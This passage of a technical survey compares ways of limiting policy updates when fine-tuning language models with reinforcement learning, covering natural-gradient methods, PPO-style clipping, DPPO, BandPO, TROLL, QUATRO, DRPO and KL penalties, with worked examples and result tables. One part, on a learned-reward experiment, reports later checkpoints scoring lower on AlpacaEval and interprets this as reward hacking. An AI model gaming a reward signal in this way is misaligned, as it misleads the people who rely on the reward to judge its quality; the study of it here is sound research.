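Each entry of $JJ^\top$ is the inner product of two responses' scores, and it is large if a step that makes one response more likely also strongly affects the other. Suppose ten responses have the same score vector, of length 1, an eleventh has a score of the same length at right angles to it, and all eleven have an advantage of 1. The other responses in the batch have negative advantages and unrelated scores. The plain gradient moves ten times as far along the shared score as along the eleventh response's score. With $c = 1$, each of the ten responses gets a weight of 1/11 and the eleventh gets 1/2, so the two movements are 0.91 and 0.5. The transformation gives less weight to responses with similar scores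 because their contributions add up and the KL divergence grows with the square of the total.

Inverting the small matrix takes little compute, but the matrix must first be formed. Sun (2026), who introduced RAT in *Randomized Advantage Transformation*, reports that the compute needed to form it is proportional to the number of parameters times the square of the number of samples. For 512 responses of 1,000 tokens each, the matrix products would need roughly a tenth of the compute of the forward and backward passes. Memory is a greater obstacle, because the matrix $J$ has 3.6 trillion entries and takes up about 7 terabytes at two bytes per entry. Working through the model one layer at a time reduces this to 17 gigabytes for a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs. Treating every token as a separate sample would enlarge the small matrix from 512 rows to 512,000.

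### ISOPO and RAT

In the second variant of ISOPO, Abrahamsen applies the identity separately to each layer during the backward pass. This avoids storing $J$ for the whole model but ignores correlations between layers. With very little damping and linearly independent scores, the update to each layer alone would change every sampled log-probability in proportion to its advantage. In a model with 100 such layers, the combined first-order change would be 100 times as large as intended, so the learning rate has to be lower.

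The first variant of ISOPO rescales each response's score by its estimated effect on KL before applying the advantage. The estimate compares that score with gradients at token positions sampled from all the responses in a small batch, so responses that repeat each other get shorter steps. In the example with ten identical responses, an accurate estimate would reduce the ratio between the two movements from 10 to about 3.2. Abrahamsen also derives another rescaling, by looking for the multiple of a response's score $v$ that lies closest to the natural gradient. For a response with advantage $A$, minimising the distance in the Fisher metric gives

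$$\lambda = A\,\frac{v^\top v}{v^\top Fv}$$

so that the update for the response is $\lambda v$. A response gets a longer step if changing its probability has little effect on the rest of the policy.

The evidence for ISOPO comes from one model, Qwen-3 with 0.6 billion parameters, on the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K. For the first variant, Abrahamsen's learning curves show the best score at each point among three runs of each baseline and two runs of ISOPO, so they reveal little about a typical run. These curves also use a different rescaling from the comparison in which ISOPO drifted less from the initial policy. The curves for the second variant show the median and range of three runs. In all cases, AdamW rescaled the resulting gradient again, parameter by parameter, so the final step was no longer the natural gradient, even where the identity had been exact.

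RAT avoids forming the matrix for the whole batch. It starts with an estimate $u$ of the update and repeatedly improves it using small blocks of samples:

$$u \leftarrow u + J_\tau^\top\big(J_\tau J_\tau^\top + cI\big)^{-1}\big(A_\tau - J_\tau u\big)$$

Here $J_\tau$ and $A_\tau$ contain the scores and advantages in one block. The term $J_\tau u$ is the part of the advantages that the current update already fits, so each iteration corrects only the remainder. Sun calls RAT's matrix the empirical Fisher, but the samples come from the policy, so the matrix is an ordinary sample estimate of $F$.

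Sun proves that each iteration multiplies the expected squared error by at most $1-\mu$ if the scores can fit the advantages exactly. Otherwise, the error shrinks at this rate down to a level set by the noise. The constant $\mu$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $J_\tau^\top(J_\tau J_\tau^\top + cI)^{-1}J_\tau$. This guarantee is too weak to be useful for a language model. With $B$ samples in a block, each matrix in the average has at most $B$ nonzero eigenvalues, all below 1, so $\mu$ is less than $B$ divided by the number of parameters. For 1,024 samples and 7 billion parameters, this bound is 0.00000015, and halving the error at the guaranteed rate would take over 4 million iterations. RAT may converge much faster in the directions that matter, but the theorem does not establish this.

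Sun tested RAT on simulated robots and video games, but not on language models, with five random seeds per method. On most of the robot tasks with separate policy and critic networks, RAT did better than K-FAC, conjugate gradients and a diagonal Fisher matrix. The diagonal method did poorly on every task, which suggests that correlations between parameters matter there. An update for the HalfCheetah robot took 9.8 milliseconds with RAT, 5.6 with K-FAC, 19.9 with conjugate gradients and 3.1 with PPO. Performance on the Humanoid robot fell substantially when Sun removed either RAT's limit on gradient length or its transformed advantages, so neither component explains the result alone.

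### Does a closer approximation improve fine-tuning?

The best evidence that a more accurate matrix can help comes from pretraining. In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 150 million parameters with the full Gauss–Newton matrix, which equals $F$ for the cross-entropy loss on the same text. With very large batches, this method needed 54 updates to reach a loss that SOAP reached in 292. A version without correlations between layers needed 78, so most of the advantage over SOAP comes from a better matrix within each layer. The comparison counts updates, not time, and each Gauss–Newton update required many steps of Muon on a simplified version of the loss. Abreu and colleagues present the method as a measure of what is possible, not as a practical optimiser.

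Fine-tuning is much shorter than pretraining and starts from a trained model, so an optimiser has less opportunity to make up the time spent estimating a matrix. In *Do Pretraining Optimizer Gains Transfer to KL Distillation?*, Ghita and Desai (2026) trained four Qwen models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters to match the next-token probabilities of larger ones. They compared AdamW and AdaGrad with SOAP, Muon and two simplified forms of Shampoo over 1,683 updates, using three random seeds for each full-length configuration. AdamW generally reached the lowest KL divergence from the teacher on held-out text, and no matrix method had a consistent advantage. SOAP often came close, but took two to three times as long as AdamW on the three smaller models. On the largest, it took 4.3 times as long in a shorter run, with no clear benefit.

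One form of Shampoo replaced the output-side factor with a single number and the other removed it, and which did better varied by model. Muon also updated the embeddings and the output layer, which its standard recipe leaves to AdamW. The results therefore apply to these versions, and most of them come from methods that only resemble the natural gradient. Ghita and Desai also tried K-FAC and Sophia, an optimiser that can estimate the Fisher diagonal from labels sampled from the model. Neither improved on the simpler methods, but these were exploratory runs with a single seed.

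The GeoSD experiments are more favourable to K-FAC. The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy on four sets of competition mathematics problems, none of which supplied training data. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 51.9. Each figure is the mean of three runs. The drift penalty is the squared Fisher–Rao distance between probability distributions, which is approximately proportional to KL divergence for small changes.

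| Distillation loss | Drift penalty | AdamW | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | None | 43.8 | 45.1 |
| Forward KL | Fisher–Rao | 48.9 | 50.6 |
| Jensen–Shannon | None | 51.8 | 52.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | Fisher–Rao | 53.8 | 56.1 |
| Hellinger | None | 52.4 | 53.8 |
| Hellinger | Fisher–Rao | 56.7 | 60.5 |

K-FAC scored higher in all six of these comparisons, and in three more that penalised distance in parameter space. The smallest differences could be noise, since single configurations in the main experiment varied by about a point between runs, but the 3.8-point gain in the last row is less likely to be. AdamW with clipped gradients also scored well below the full method, so the gain probably doesn't come only from preventing oversized steps. The choice of loss mattered more than the optimiser. With forward KL, the model ended below its starting point even when K-FAC and the drift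 penalty were used together.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. On held-out problems from the training source, K-FAC changed GeoSD's accuracy by at most 0.6 points. Ghita and Desai measured only how well the student matched its teacher on the same kind of text as in training, where GeoSD's results would also suggest little difference. Similarly, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that Muon reached a marginally lower validation loss than AdamW on four datasets, with no difference in judged task quality, but retained more of the model's general ability to follow instructions. A preconditioner might therefore affect how well a model keeps its existing abilities more than how well it learns the new task. Muon does not estimate $F$, so this pattern would not show that the Fisher matrix is responsible.

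Tuning can easily produce differences of this size. In the experiments by O'Neill and colleagues, Muon's best learning rate was about a third of AdamW's, so a comparison at a shared rate would have understated one optimizer's performance. In a separate test with AdamW and LoRA, switching from a constant learning rate to cosine decay lowered validation loss by an average of 0.045 nats at the recommended rate. At three times that rate, constant-rate runs ended 1.7 to 5 nats above their best checkpoint. The GeoSD ablation reused the main experiment's settings, so tuning AdamW separately might have improved its result.

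No experiment has isolated the benefit of a closer approximation to $F$ in fine-tuning. GeoSD comes closest, but its K-FAC factors may not estimate $F$, and its objective is distillation rather than reward. A direct test would give each method the same responses and advantages, rescale every update to the same measured KL divergence on fresh prompts, and compare the rewards. Differences in learning rate and oversized steps would then not affect the comparison, and a closer approximation to $F$ should produce more reward at the same KL divergence.

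## Limiting each policy update by clipping or by measured divergence

Most reinforcement learning runs for language models take ordinary gradient steps, usually with Adam, without computing a Fisher matrix. The training code checks how far each sampled token's probability has moved from its value under the rollout policy, and tokens whose probability has moved too far stop contributing to the next step. PPO and GRPO measure this movement by the importance ratio, while several newer methods estimate the total variation or the KL divergence. Unlike CAPO, which predicts the effect of a step before taking it, these methods measure movement that has already happened.

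### The clipped objective

For each token in a response, PPO maximises

$$\min\big(rA,\; \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big), \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{rollout}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The clip function leaves $r$ unchanged inside the interval and otherwise replaces it with the nearest endpoint. The gradient of $rA$ is $rA$ times the token's score. A clipped ratio is constant, so its gradient is zero, and the token contributes nothing to the update when the minimum selects the clipped term. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this happens in two of the six combinations of ratio range and advantage sign: $r > 1.2$ with $A > 0$, and $r < 0.8$ with $A < 0$.

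| Advantage | Importance ratio | Selected term | Token's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above 1.2 | $1.2A$ | Off |
| Positive | 0.8 to 1.2 | $rA$ | On |
| Positive | Below 0.8 | $rA$ | On |
| Negative | Above 1.2 | $rA$ | On |
| Negative | 0.8 to 1.2 | $rA$ | On |
| Negative | Below 0.8 | $0.8A$ | Off |

In the third and fourth rows, the ratio is outside the interval, but the token still contributes to the gradient because the step would move its probability back towards its rollout value.

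GRPO applies the same rule, but many GRPO runs use a variant called Clip-Higher, which raises the upper limit to about 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. The higher limit lets rare tokens in good responses gain a little more probability before their gradient becomes zero.

### Why clipping does not enforce a KL limit

Before the first gradient step on a new batch, the current policy and the rollout policy should be identical, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. In the earlier example with three responses, a learning rate of 65 moved the policy by 13 nats in a single step, and PPO would have taken the same step.

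On later steps, clipping removes a token's gradient but does not reverse it, so nothing pulls the token's probability back. The probability can keep moving in the same direction, because updates for other tokens change the same parameters and Adam's momentum still contains the earlier gradients.

The rule also applies only to the tokens that the rollout policy sampled. Suppose a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. Its ratio is 0.808, just inside the clipping interval. The combined probability of all other tokens has risen from 0.01 to 0.20, a ratio of 20, but on average 99 out of 100 samples are the common token and show no violation.

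Even if the ratio for every token in the vocabulary stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, the KL divergence could reach 0.02 nats per token. That is twice TRPO's limit, and it would add up to 20 nats over a 1,000-token response.

### One ratio as an estimate of total variation

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, relate the clipping rule to total variation through the identity

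$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\pi_{\text{rollout}}}\big[\,|r-1|\,\big]$$

PPO tests whether $|r-1|$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ for one sampled token. Half of $|r-1|$ is a single-sample estimate of the total variation between the old and new policies. In the example where the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.645, 0.263 and 0.092, the total variation is 0.063, but the estimate is 0.039 if the first or third token is sampled and 0.157 if the second is. With a positive advantage, even Clip-Higher would clip the second token, although the KL divergence of the whole update is about 0.01 nats.

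The error depends on how likely the token was. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100 and PPO blocks any further rise. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, PPO lets it fall further. Assuming that the other tokens keep their relative probabilities, the total variation is 0.0099 for the rise and 0.19 for the fall, and the KL divergences are 0.0095 and 0.18 nats. PPO therefore allows a change about 19 times as large as the one it blocks, by either measure.

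Rare tokens also make the estimate very noisy. In *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show that the variance of $|r-1|$ contains a term that sums, over tokens, the squared change in probability divided by the rollout probability. The rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 adds 0.98 to that term, while the much larger fall from 0.99 to 0.80 adds only 0.04. Rare tokens are sampled often enough for this to matter, since tokens with a probability of at most 0.01 made up 7.8% of those sampled from the base model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base.

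To test whether clipping rare tokens slows down learning, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and removed both clipping limits for tokens with a rollout probability below 0.1. The model learned substantially faster, and training remained stable. Removing only the upper limit kept the outputs varied but didn't speed up learning much. Removing only the lower limit gave the fastest start, but performance later dropped as the outputs lost their variety.

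They also listed the tokens that GRPO clips most often and found many numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which they consider essential for reasoning. This is weaker evidence because the lists rank tokens by raw count, which puts any common token on them, including "the", "of" and the comma.

### Replacing the ratio with a divergence

Qi and colleagues propose divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), which keeps the structure of clipping but changes the test for when a token's gradient is removed. DPPO removes the gradient if the step would move the token's probability further from its rollout value and the divergence $D$ between the next-token distributions of the rollout and current policies already exceeds a threshold $\delta$.

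Storing the full distributions for every position would take too much memory, so DPPO merges outcomes. The two-outcome version distinguishes only the sampled token from all the others. If the token's probability is $p$ under the rollout policy and $q$ under the current one, the two divergences are

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}} = |p-q|, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = p\ln\frac pq + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The top-K version keeps the 20 most probable tokens and the sampled one, and merges the rest. Merging outcomes never increases the divergence, so both versions give a lower bound on its true value. For example, if the probabilities of three tokens change from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the total variation is 0.2. If the sampled token is the first, the two-outcome version merges the other two and returns zero. The top-K version misses much less. In one RLHF run, the 20 most probable tokens had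 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps.

The next table shows how far a sampled token's probability can move before each rule sets that token's gradient to zero. The thresholds come from Qi and colleagues.

| Rollout probability | Clip-Higher (0.8 to 1.28) | Two-outcome total variation, $\delta=0.15$ | Two-outcome KL, $\delta=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00008 to 0.000128 | 0 to 0.150 | 0 to 0.049 |
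| 0.01 | 0.008 to 0.0128 | 0 to 0.16 | 0.00002 to 0.078 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.64 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 to 1 | 0.84 to 1 | 0.92 to 1 |

With the total variation threshold, DPPO does not limit how far any single rare token can be suppressed, because a token whose probability starts below 0.15 can fall to zero without ever losing its gradient. Like clipping, DPPO also fails to shorten the first step on a batch or to pull back a token whose probability has moved too far.

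### What the improvement bound guarantees

Because TRPO's improvement bound is useless without a discount, Qi and colleagues derive a version for responses of at most $T$ tokens:

$$J(\pi_\theta) - J(\pi_{\text{rollout}}) \;\ge\; L' - 2\xi T(T-1)D_{\max}^2$$

Here $\xi$ is the largest absolute reward, and $D_{\max}$ is the largest total variation over all positions and preceding texts. $L'$ is the surrogate objective's estimate of the gain. As in TRPO's bound, its error comes from changes at two or more positions. Each of the $T(T-1)/2$ pairs of positions contributes at most $4\xi D_{\max}^2$ to the error.

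For responses of 1,000 tokens, rewards between −1 and 1, and a $D_{\max}$ of 0.001, the error term is 2 × 1,000 × 999 × 0.000001, or about 2. The expected reward can't rise by more than 2, so the bound can guarantee almost no improvement at that step size. In general, $L'$ is at most $2\xi TD_{\max}$, and the bound can certify an improvement only if $D_{\max}$ is below $1/(T-1)$. At 0.0001, the error term is 0.02 and $L'$ can be as large as 0.2, so the bound can certify an improvement. At DPPO's threshold of 0.15, the error term would be about 45,000.

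A second bound replaces the error term with $4\xi\bar D$, where $\bar D$ is the expected sum of the total variations over a response. Qi and colleagues recommend it for long responses because it grows with $T$ rather than $T^2$. But $L'$ is at most $2\xi\bar D$, so the right-hand side is always negative whenever the policy has changed. The bound therefore limits how much worse an update can make the policy but cannot prove that the update improved it, so the evidence for DPPO must come from the experiments.

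### When generating and training software disagree

Training systems usually generate responses with one program and compute gradients with another. Even with identical parameters, the two can give a token different probabilities, because they round numbers and implement some operations differently. Qi and colleagues call this the training–inference mismatch. As a result, the importance ratio may not be 1 even on a new batch.

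Suppose the generating software gives a token a probability of 0.010 and the training software gives it 0.013. The ratio is 1.3 before any update, so Clip-Higher blocks the token if its advantage is positive. The difference in probability is only 0.003, which is too small for DPPO to block the token.

Open-source code commonly recomputes the old probabilities with the training software and measures movement from those, which hides the mismatch with the generating software. Suppose the generating software gave a token a probability of 0.60, the training software gives it 0.50 with the same parameters, and an update lowers this to 0.38. The fall from the recomputed value is 0.12, which is within a threshold of 0.15, but the fall from the rollout policy's value is 0.22, which exceeds it. The improvement bound depends on the second figure because the responses came from the rollout policy.

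Qi and colleagues compared these choices on 1,460 mathematics problems that their 1.5-billion-parameter starting model could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable method should reach nearly 100% accuracy. They took four gradient steps per batch and used a low-precision number format to expose instabilities.

| Method | What limits the update | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient with importance ratios | Nothing | Mismatch grew, then performance collapsed |
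| The same, with ratios capped at 3 | Nothing beyond the cap | Collapsed earlier |
| PPO-style clipping (MiniRL) | Ratio to recomputed probabilities | Collapsed |
| DPPO with two-outcome KL | Divergence from recomputed probabilities | Collapsed |
| DPPO | Divergence from the rollout policy | Stable, with nearly perfect final rewards |

The collapses occurred even at the usual small learning rates, near 10⁻⁶. The two DPPO rows are the most informative because they differ only in where the trust region is centred. Using the rollout probabilities directly also avoids the recomputation, which Qi and colleagues put at about 25% of training compute.

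### A small share of harmful updates

To find out which updates cause the collapse, Qi and colleagues started from the unlimited policy gradient and added the weakest restriction that would stabilise it. Ignoring tokens that had a negative advantage and whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5 from the rollout value was enough. At most 0.5% of updates met both conditions. Raising the threshold to 0.8 did not prevent the collapse, nor did keeping it at 0.5 but measuring the fall from recomputed probabilities instead of the rollout values.

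Removing these few updates prevented the collapse, so they were probably a cause of it. Qi and colleagues suggest that strongly penalising a high-probability token damages what the model has learned, though they did not test this explanation. The experiment covered one small model and used a threshold of 0.5, far looser than DPPO's usual 0.15 or 0.2, so it does not show that stability requires the tighter threshold.

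### Larger runs and a learned reward

In five larger experiments, Qi and colleagues trained models of 8 and 30 billion parameters on about 13,000 mathematics problems and tested them on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. DPPO learned faster than GRPO with Clip-Higher and reached a higher final score in all five. GRPO collapsed in one. All methods measured the policy's movement from the rollout policy, so the choice of reference policy does not explain the difference between DPPO and GRPO.

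The 30-billion-parameter models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks. The generation and training software can choose different subnetworks for the same token, which increases the mismatch. A common remedy is to record the choices made during generation and repeat them during training. DPPO did better without this remedy than the other methods did with it, and adding it improved DPPO further.

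The two-outcome and top-20 versions performed about equally well, so the extra precision of the top-20 version seems unnecessary, at least on mathematics problems. In a separate test, results changed little for total variation thresholds between 0.10 and 0.20 or KL thresholds between 0.05 and 0.15.

Three more runs used a learned reward model instead of an answer checker, and DPPO raised the reward faster than GRPO in all three. For the run that trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Qi and colleagues also tested the result on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares each answer with one from a reference model. The win rates below are corrected for answer length.

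| Model | Reward at step 150 | AlpacaEval win rate at step 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 59.4% |
| GRPO | 36.7 | 77.1% |
| DPPO | 51.3 | 80.9% |

By step 450, the rewards had risen to 45.2 for GRPO and 70.3 for DPPO, but later checkpoints scored lower on AlpacaEval than earlier ones. Qi and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, so they report results from step 150. DPPO thus reaches a higher reward in the same number of steps, but this helps only while the reward model is accurate. The win rates are also somewhat optimistic because the same benchmark was used to choose the checkpoint and to compute the final score.

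### Truncating weights without a trust region

CISPO, a method from the developers of the model MiniMax-M1, takes the opposite approach. It limits the importance weight and never switches off a token's gradient. Each token contributes

$$\min(r, C)\,A\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $C$ is a constant such as 3 or 5. If a token in a good response has a ratio of 100, PPO gives its score a weight of zero and CISPO gives it a weight of $C$ times the advantage. The argument for this is that words such as "Wait", which can redirect a chain of reasoning, often start with low probabilities and so have high ratios. Clipping discards exactly those tokens, while truncation keeps them and limits the noise from extreme ratios. The cost is that nothing stops the policy from moving further away from the rollout policy.

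CISPO, a policy gradient method with capped ratios, collapsed early in the 1,460-problem test. It also collapsed in one of the larger experiments and fluctuated or declined in two others. Qi and colleagues suspect that the cap itself does harm by reducing the influence of rare tokens. However, their larger runs capped ratios at 5 by default for every method, including DPPO, so training can be stable with a cap if the policy also has a trust region.

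*QUATRO* (Lee, Lyou and colleagues, 2026), which shares no authors with DPPO, found that CISPO performed about as well as GRPO. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 7,500 mathematics problems with several methods. Averaged across six benchmarks, CISPO solved 31.6% of problems with one attempt each and 64.3% with 256 attempts, compared with 31.7% and 64.4% for GRPO. These scores show no sign of a collapse, or of the benefit CISPO is meant to provide for rare but important tokens.

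Yao and colleagues, several of whom worked on the DPPO paper, also report more mixed results than that paper did. They ran the policy gradient with neither clipping nor a cap in six settings. In some of them it did well, and adding clipping or a DPPO-style mask made the results worse. In three of the six, performance dropped during training, most clearly with a 4-billion-parameter model whose accuracy fell from 0.25 to 0.17. These results suggest that a trust region protects against a fairly common failure but isn't necessary in every run.

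### An independent version of the same rule

*BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem with rare tokens. For a token with rollout probability $p$, it finds the highest and lowest probabilities the token could have while the whole next-token distribution stays within a divergence of $\delta$ of the rollout distribution. At both extremes, all other tokens keep their relative probabilities, because changing those would add divergence without moving the token's own probability. This reduces a problem with over 100,000 unknowns to an equation with one unknown.

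For total variation, the solution is to clip the ratio at $1 \pm \delta/p$. Yao and colleagues show that DPPO's two-outcome rule takes the same form. BandPO and DPPO also agree for KL divergence, because the equation that BandPO solves, with TRPO's direction of KL, sets DPPO's two-outcome KL equal to $\delta$. Both papers usually set the KL threshold to 0.05. BandPO needs a numerical search or a lookup table to find the limits for KL. DPPO reaches the same decision with less computation by calculating the divergence and comparing it with the threshold.

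The experiments in BandPO are therefore an independent check on DPPO's rule, although neither paper tests the other's method. The table gives the average accuracy on three sets of competition problems, with 32 responses per problem.

| Model | GRPO | Clip-Higher | BandPO with KL, $\delta=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 39.5 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 17.6 | 20.5 | 22.0 |
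| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.0 | 48.4 | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 |

BandPO's gains over Clip-Higher range from 0.8 to 3.1 points, smaller than one might expect from the DPPO results. When Li and colleagues loosened BandPO's limits for common tokens to match Clip-Higher's, average accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.5 points. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from restricting common tokens more tightly, as the analysis of total variation would predict.

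In the 3-billion-parameter run, BandPO clipped about as many tokens as ordinary GRPO, but almost none of them were rare tokens that had become more likely. With fixed limits, such tokens made up about 20% of all clipped tokens, and up to 60% early in GRPO training. The improvement therefore came from changing which tokens were clipped.

### Projection onto a KL region

Clipping, DPPO and BandPO all discard a token's gradient at the limit. Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, keep it by changing the distribution that enters the objective. If the current next-token distribution is more than $\epsilon$ nats from the rollout distribution, TROLL replaces it with the closest one that satisfies the limit, which is proportional to

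$$\pi_{\text{rollout}}^{\,\eta/(1+\eta)}\;\pi_\theta^{\,1/(1+\eta)}$$

A one-dimensional search finds the $\eta$ that meets the limit exactly. Suppose the rollout probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and training has raised the second logit by 2.5, bringing the second token's probability to 0.75. For a limit of 0.01 nats, $\eta$ is about 6.5. The projection reduces the logit's rise to 0.33 and gives probabilities of 0.649, 0.258 and 0.093.

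The code differentiates through the projection. Raising the second logit further would not change the projected distribution, so the gradient in that direction is zero. The gradient can still point towards a different distribution at the edge of the region. The model's own distribution is not projected, so it can be further from the rollout policy than the limit allows. To correct this, TROLL adds a KL penalty that pulls the model's distribution towards the projected one.

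TROLL keeps at most 64 tokens per position, and 5 to 10 are usually enough to cover 99.999% of the probability. Becker and colleagues describe the extra computation as modest, and it does not grow with model size. They compared TROLL with clipping for five ways of computing and normalising advantages. With Qwen3-8B and GRPO, the success rate on held-out problems was 69.1% with TROLL and 64.0% with clipping. On a broader set of benchmarks, the difference was one point, and clipping was slightly ahead with one variant of GRPO. The largest gap was for GSPO, which clips the geometric mean of a response's ratios. GSPO diverged and ended at 0% with clipping but reached 70.6% with TROLL.

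A tighter limit slowed learning but reached about the same final result, while a looser limit reached a lower one. None of these experiments used mixture-of-experts models or models with more than 14 billion parameters, so they do not cover the models in which the mismatch is largest.

### A KL budget for each prompt

QUATRO limits the KL divergence of whole responses, separately for each prompt. As with a KL penalty, the best policy within such a limit is proportional to the rollout policy times $e^{R/\lambda}$, where $R$ is the reward. The code finds $\lambda$ for each prompt by minimising

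$$\lambda\Big(\delta + \ln \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{R_i/\lambda}\Big)$$

over the $N$ sampled responses. For example, with a limit of 0.01 nats and rewards of 1 and 0, a prompt with four correct responses out of eight has a $\lambda$ of about 3.5, and the target policy answers it correctly 57% of the time. If only one response in eight is correct, $\lambda$ is about 2.6 and the target rises from 12.5% to 17.4%.

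QUATRO's training objective then moves each response's probability towards its target and reverses direction if the probability overshoots, a correction that clipping lacks. However, the limit applies to the target rather than to the gradient step, so a step can still exceed it, especially when $\lambda$ is estimated from so few responses. The search for $\lambda$ uses rewards that the code already has, so it adds little training time.

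Lee and colleagues report that QUATRO stayed stable with up to ten times the usual learning rate and with several updates per batch, while GSPO deteriorated. QUATRO's effect on accuracy depends on the budget. The table shows the percentage of problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved at least once.

| Method | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.7 | 64.4 |
| GSPO | 32.2 | 60.9 |
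| QUATRO, $\delta = 0.1$ | 32.6 | 63.7 |
| QUATRO, $\delta = 0.01$ | 31.0 | 65.8 |
| QUATRO, $\delta = 0.001$ | 29.7 | 68.7 |

A tight budget keeps the model's answers more varied, which helps if a user can generate many answers and check them. For a single answer, the tightest budget did worse than the baselines. A tight budget can therefore appear to help or hurt if a developer reports only one of these results.

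### A smooth penalty in place of a cut-off

Yao and colleagues object that DPPO's gradient changes abruptly at the threshold and offers no correction beyond it. Their alternative, DRPO, multiplies each token's gradient by

$$w = 1 \mp \frac{|q-p|}{\delta}$$

with the minus sign if the step moves the probability away from its rollout value and the plus sign if it moves it back. The weight falls steadily to zero as the change in probability approaches $\delta$ and becomes negative beyond it, which pushes the token back. Calculating it takes only a few operations per token.

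In six settings, some with 8-bit arithmetic, and with models of up to 35 billion parameters, DRPO matched or exceeded the best accuracy of the other methods. The comparison somewhat overstates DRPO's advantage over DPPO, because the main results use a DPPO threshold of 0.15 throughout. In a separate search with 8-bit arithmetic, a threshold of 0.6 worked best and brought DPPO about level with DRPO.

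It is also unclear why DRPO works. Yao and colleagues give its threshold as 12.5, but a probability can't change by more than 1. Under their formula, the weight would then always lie between 0.92 and 1.08, so it could never reach zero or change sign. Yet they attribute most of the gain to the corrective push outside DPPO's threshold. Perhaps 12.5 is the penalty's coefficient, not the threshold. If the figure is correct, DRPO has almost no trust region, and something else must explain its stability.

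### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it limits | Beyond the limit | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and GRPO | Ratio of the sampled token | Gradient off | None |
| CISPO | Size of the importance weight | Weight stays at the cap | None |
| DPPO | Two-outcome or top-20 divergence at each position | Gradient off | Negligible |
| BandPO | Two-outcome divergence, expressed as a ratio | Gradient off | A search or lookup table for KL |
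| TROLL | KL of each next-token distribution | Projection and a pull towards it | Modest, independent of model size |
| QUATRO | KL of whole responses to each prompt | Gradient reverses | One small search per prompt |
| DRPO | Change in the sampled token's probability | Gradient reverses, in theory | A few operations per token |

There is fairly good evidence that a divergence is a better test than a fixed ratio, since groups with no authors in common found gains over clipping with DPPO, BandPO and TROLL. There is much less evidence about which divergence-based method to choose. Of DPPO, BandPO, TROLL, QUATRO and DRPO, only DRPO and DPPO have been compared directly, and those two share some authors. Most of the experiments also train on mathematics problems with checkable answers, where a policy that moves quickly towards higher reward is usually getting better.

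## Penalising distance from the reference model

A limit on each update does not limit total drift, so developers usually add a KL penalty and maximise

$$J_\beta(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

averaged over prompts. For a single prompt, we can write down the best policy exactly.

### The optimal policy

Define the distribution

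$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $R(y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\ln Z$. If we substitute this for the reward in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and

$$J_\beta(\theta) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

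The first term does not depend on the policy, so the unique optimum is $\pi^*$, where the KL divergence is zero.

Suppose the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, only the second earns a reward of 1, and $\beta = 0.5$. Multiplying the second probability by $e^2 = 7.39$ and then dividing all three values by $Z = 2.28$ gives about (0.31, 0.65, 0.04). This policy is 0.47 nats from the reference model. Its objective is 0.65 − 0.5 × 0.47 = 0.41, compared with 0.2 for the reference model. A policy that always gave the second response would score only 0.195, because the penalty would cancel most of the reward.

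The first and third responses have the same reward, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at 7 to 1. A response that the reference model never produces still has zero probability, however high its reward.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and $e^{R/\beta}$ as the evidence. (They write the objective as proportional to the negative KL divergence from $\pi^*$, omitting the constant $\beta\ln Z$.) Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward. They point out that this would happen even if the reward were perfect and training explored every response, so they consider the penalty part of the definition of the desired policy and not just a safeguard for training.

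### The Hessian and the Newton step

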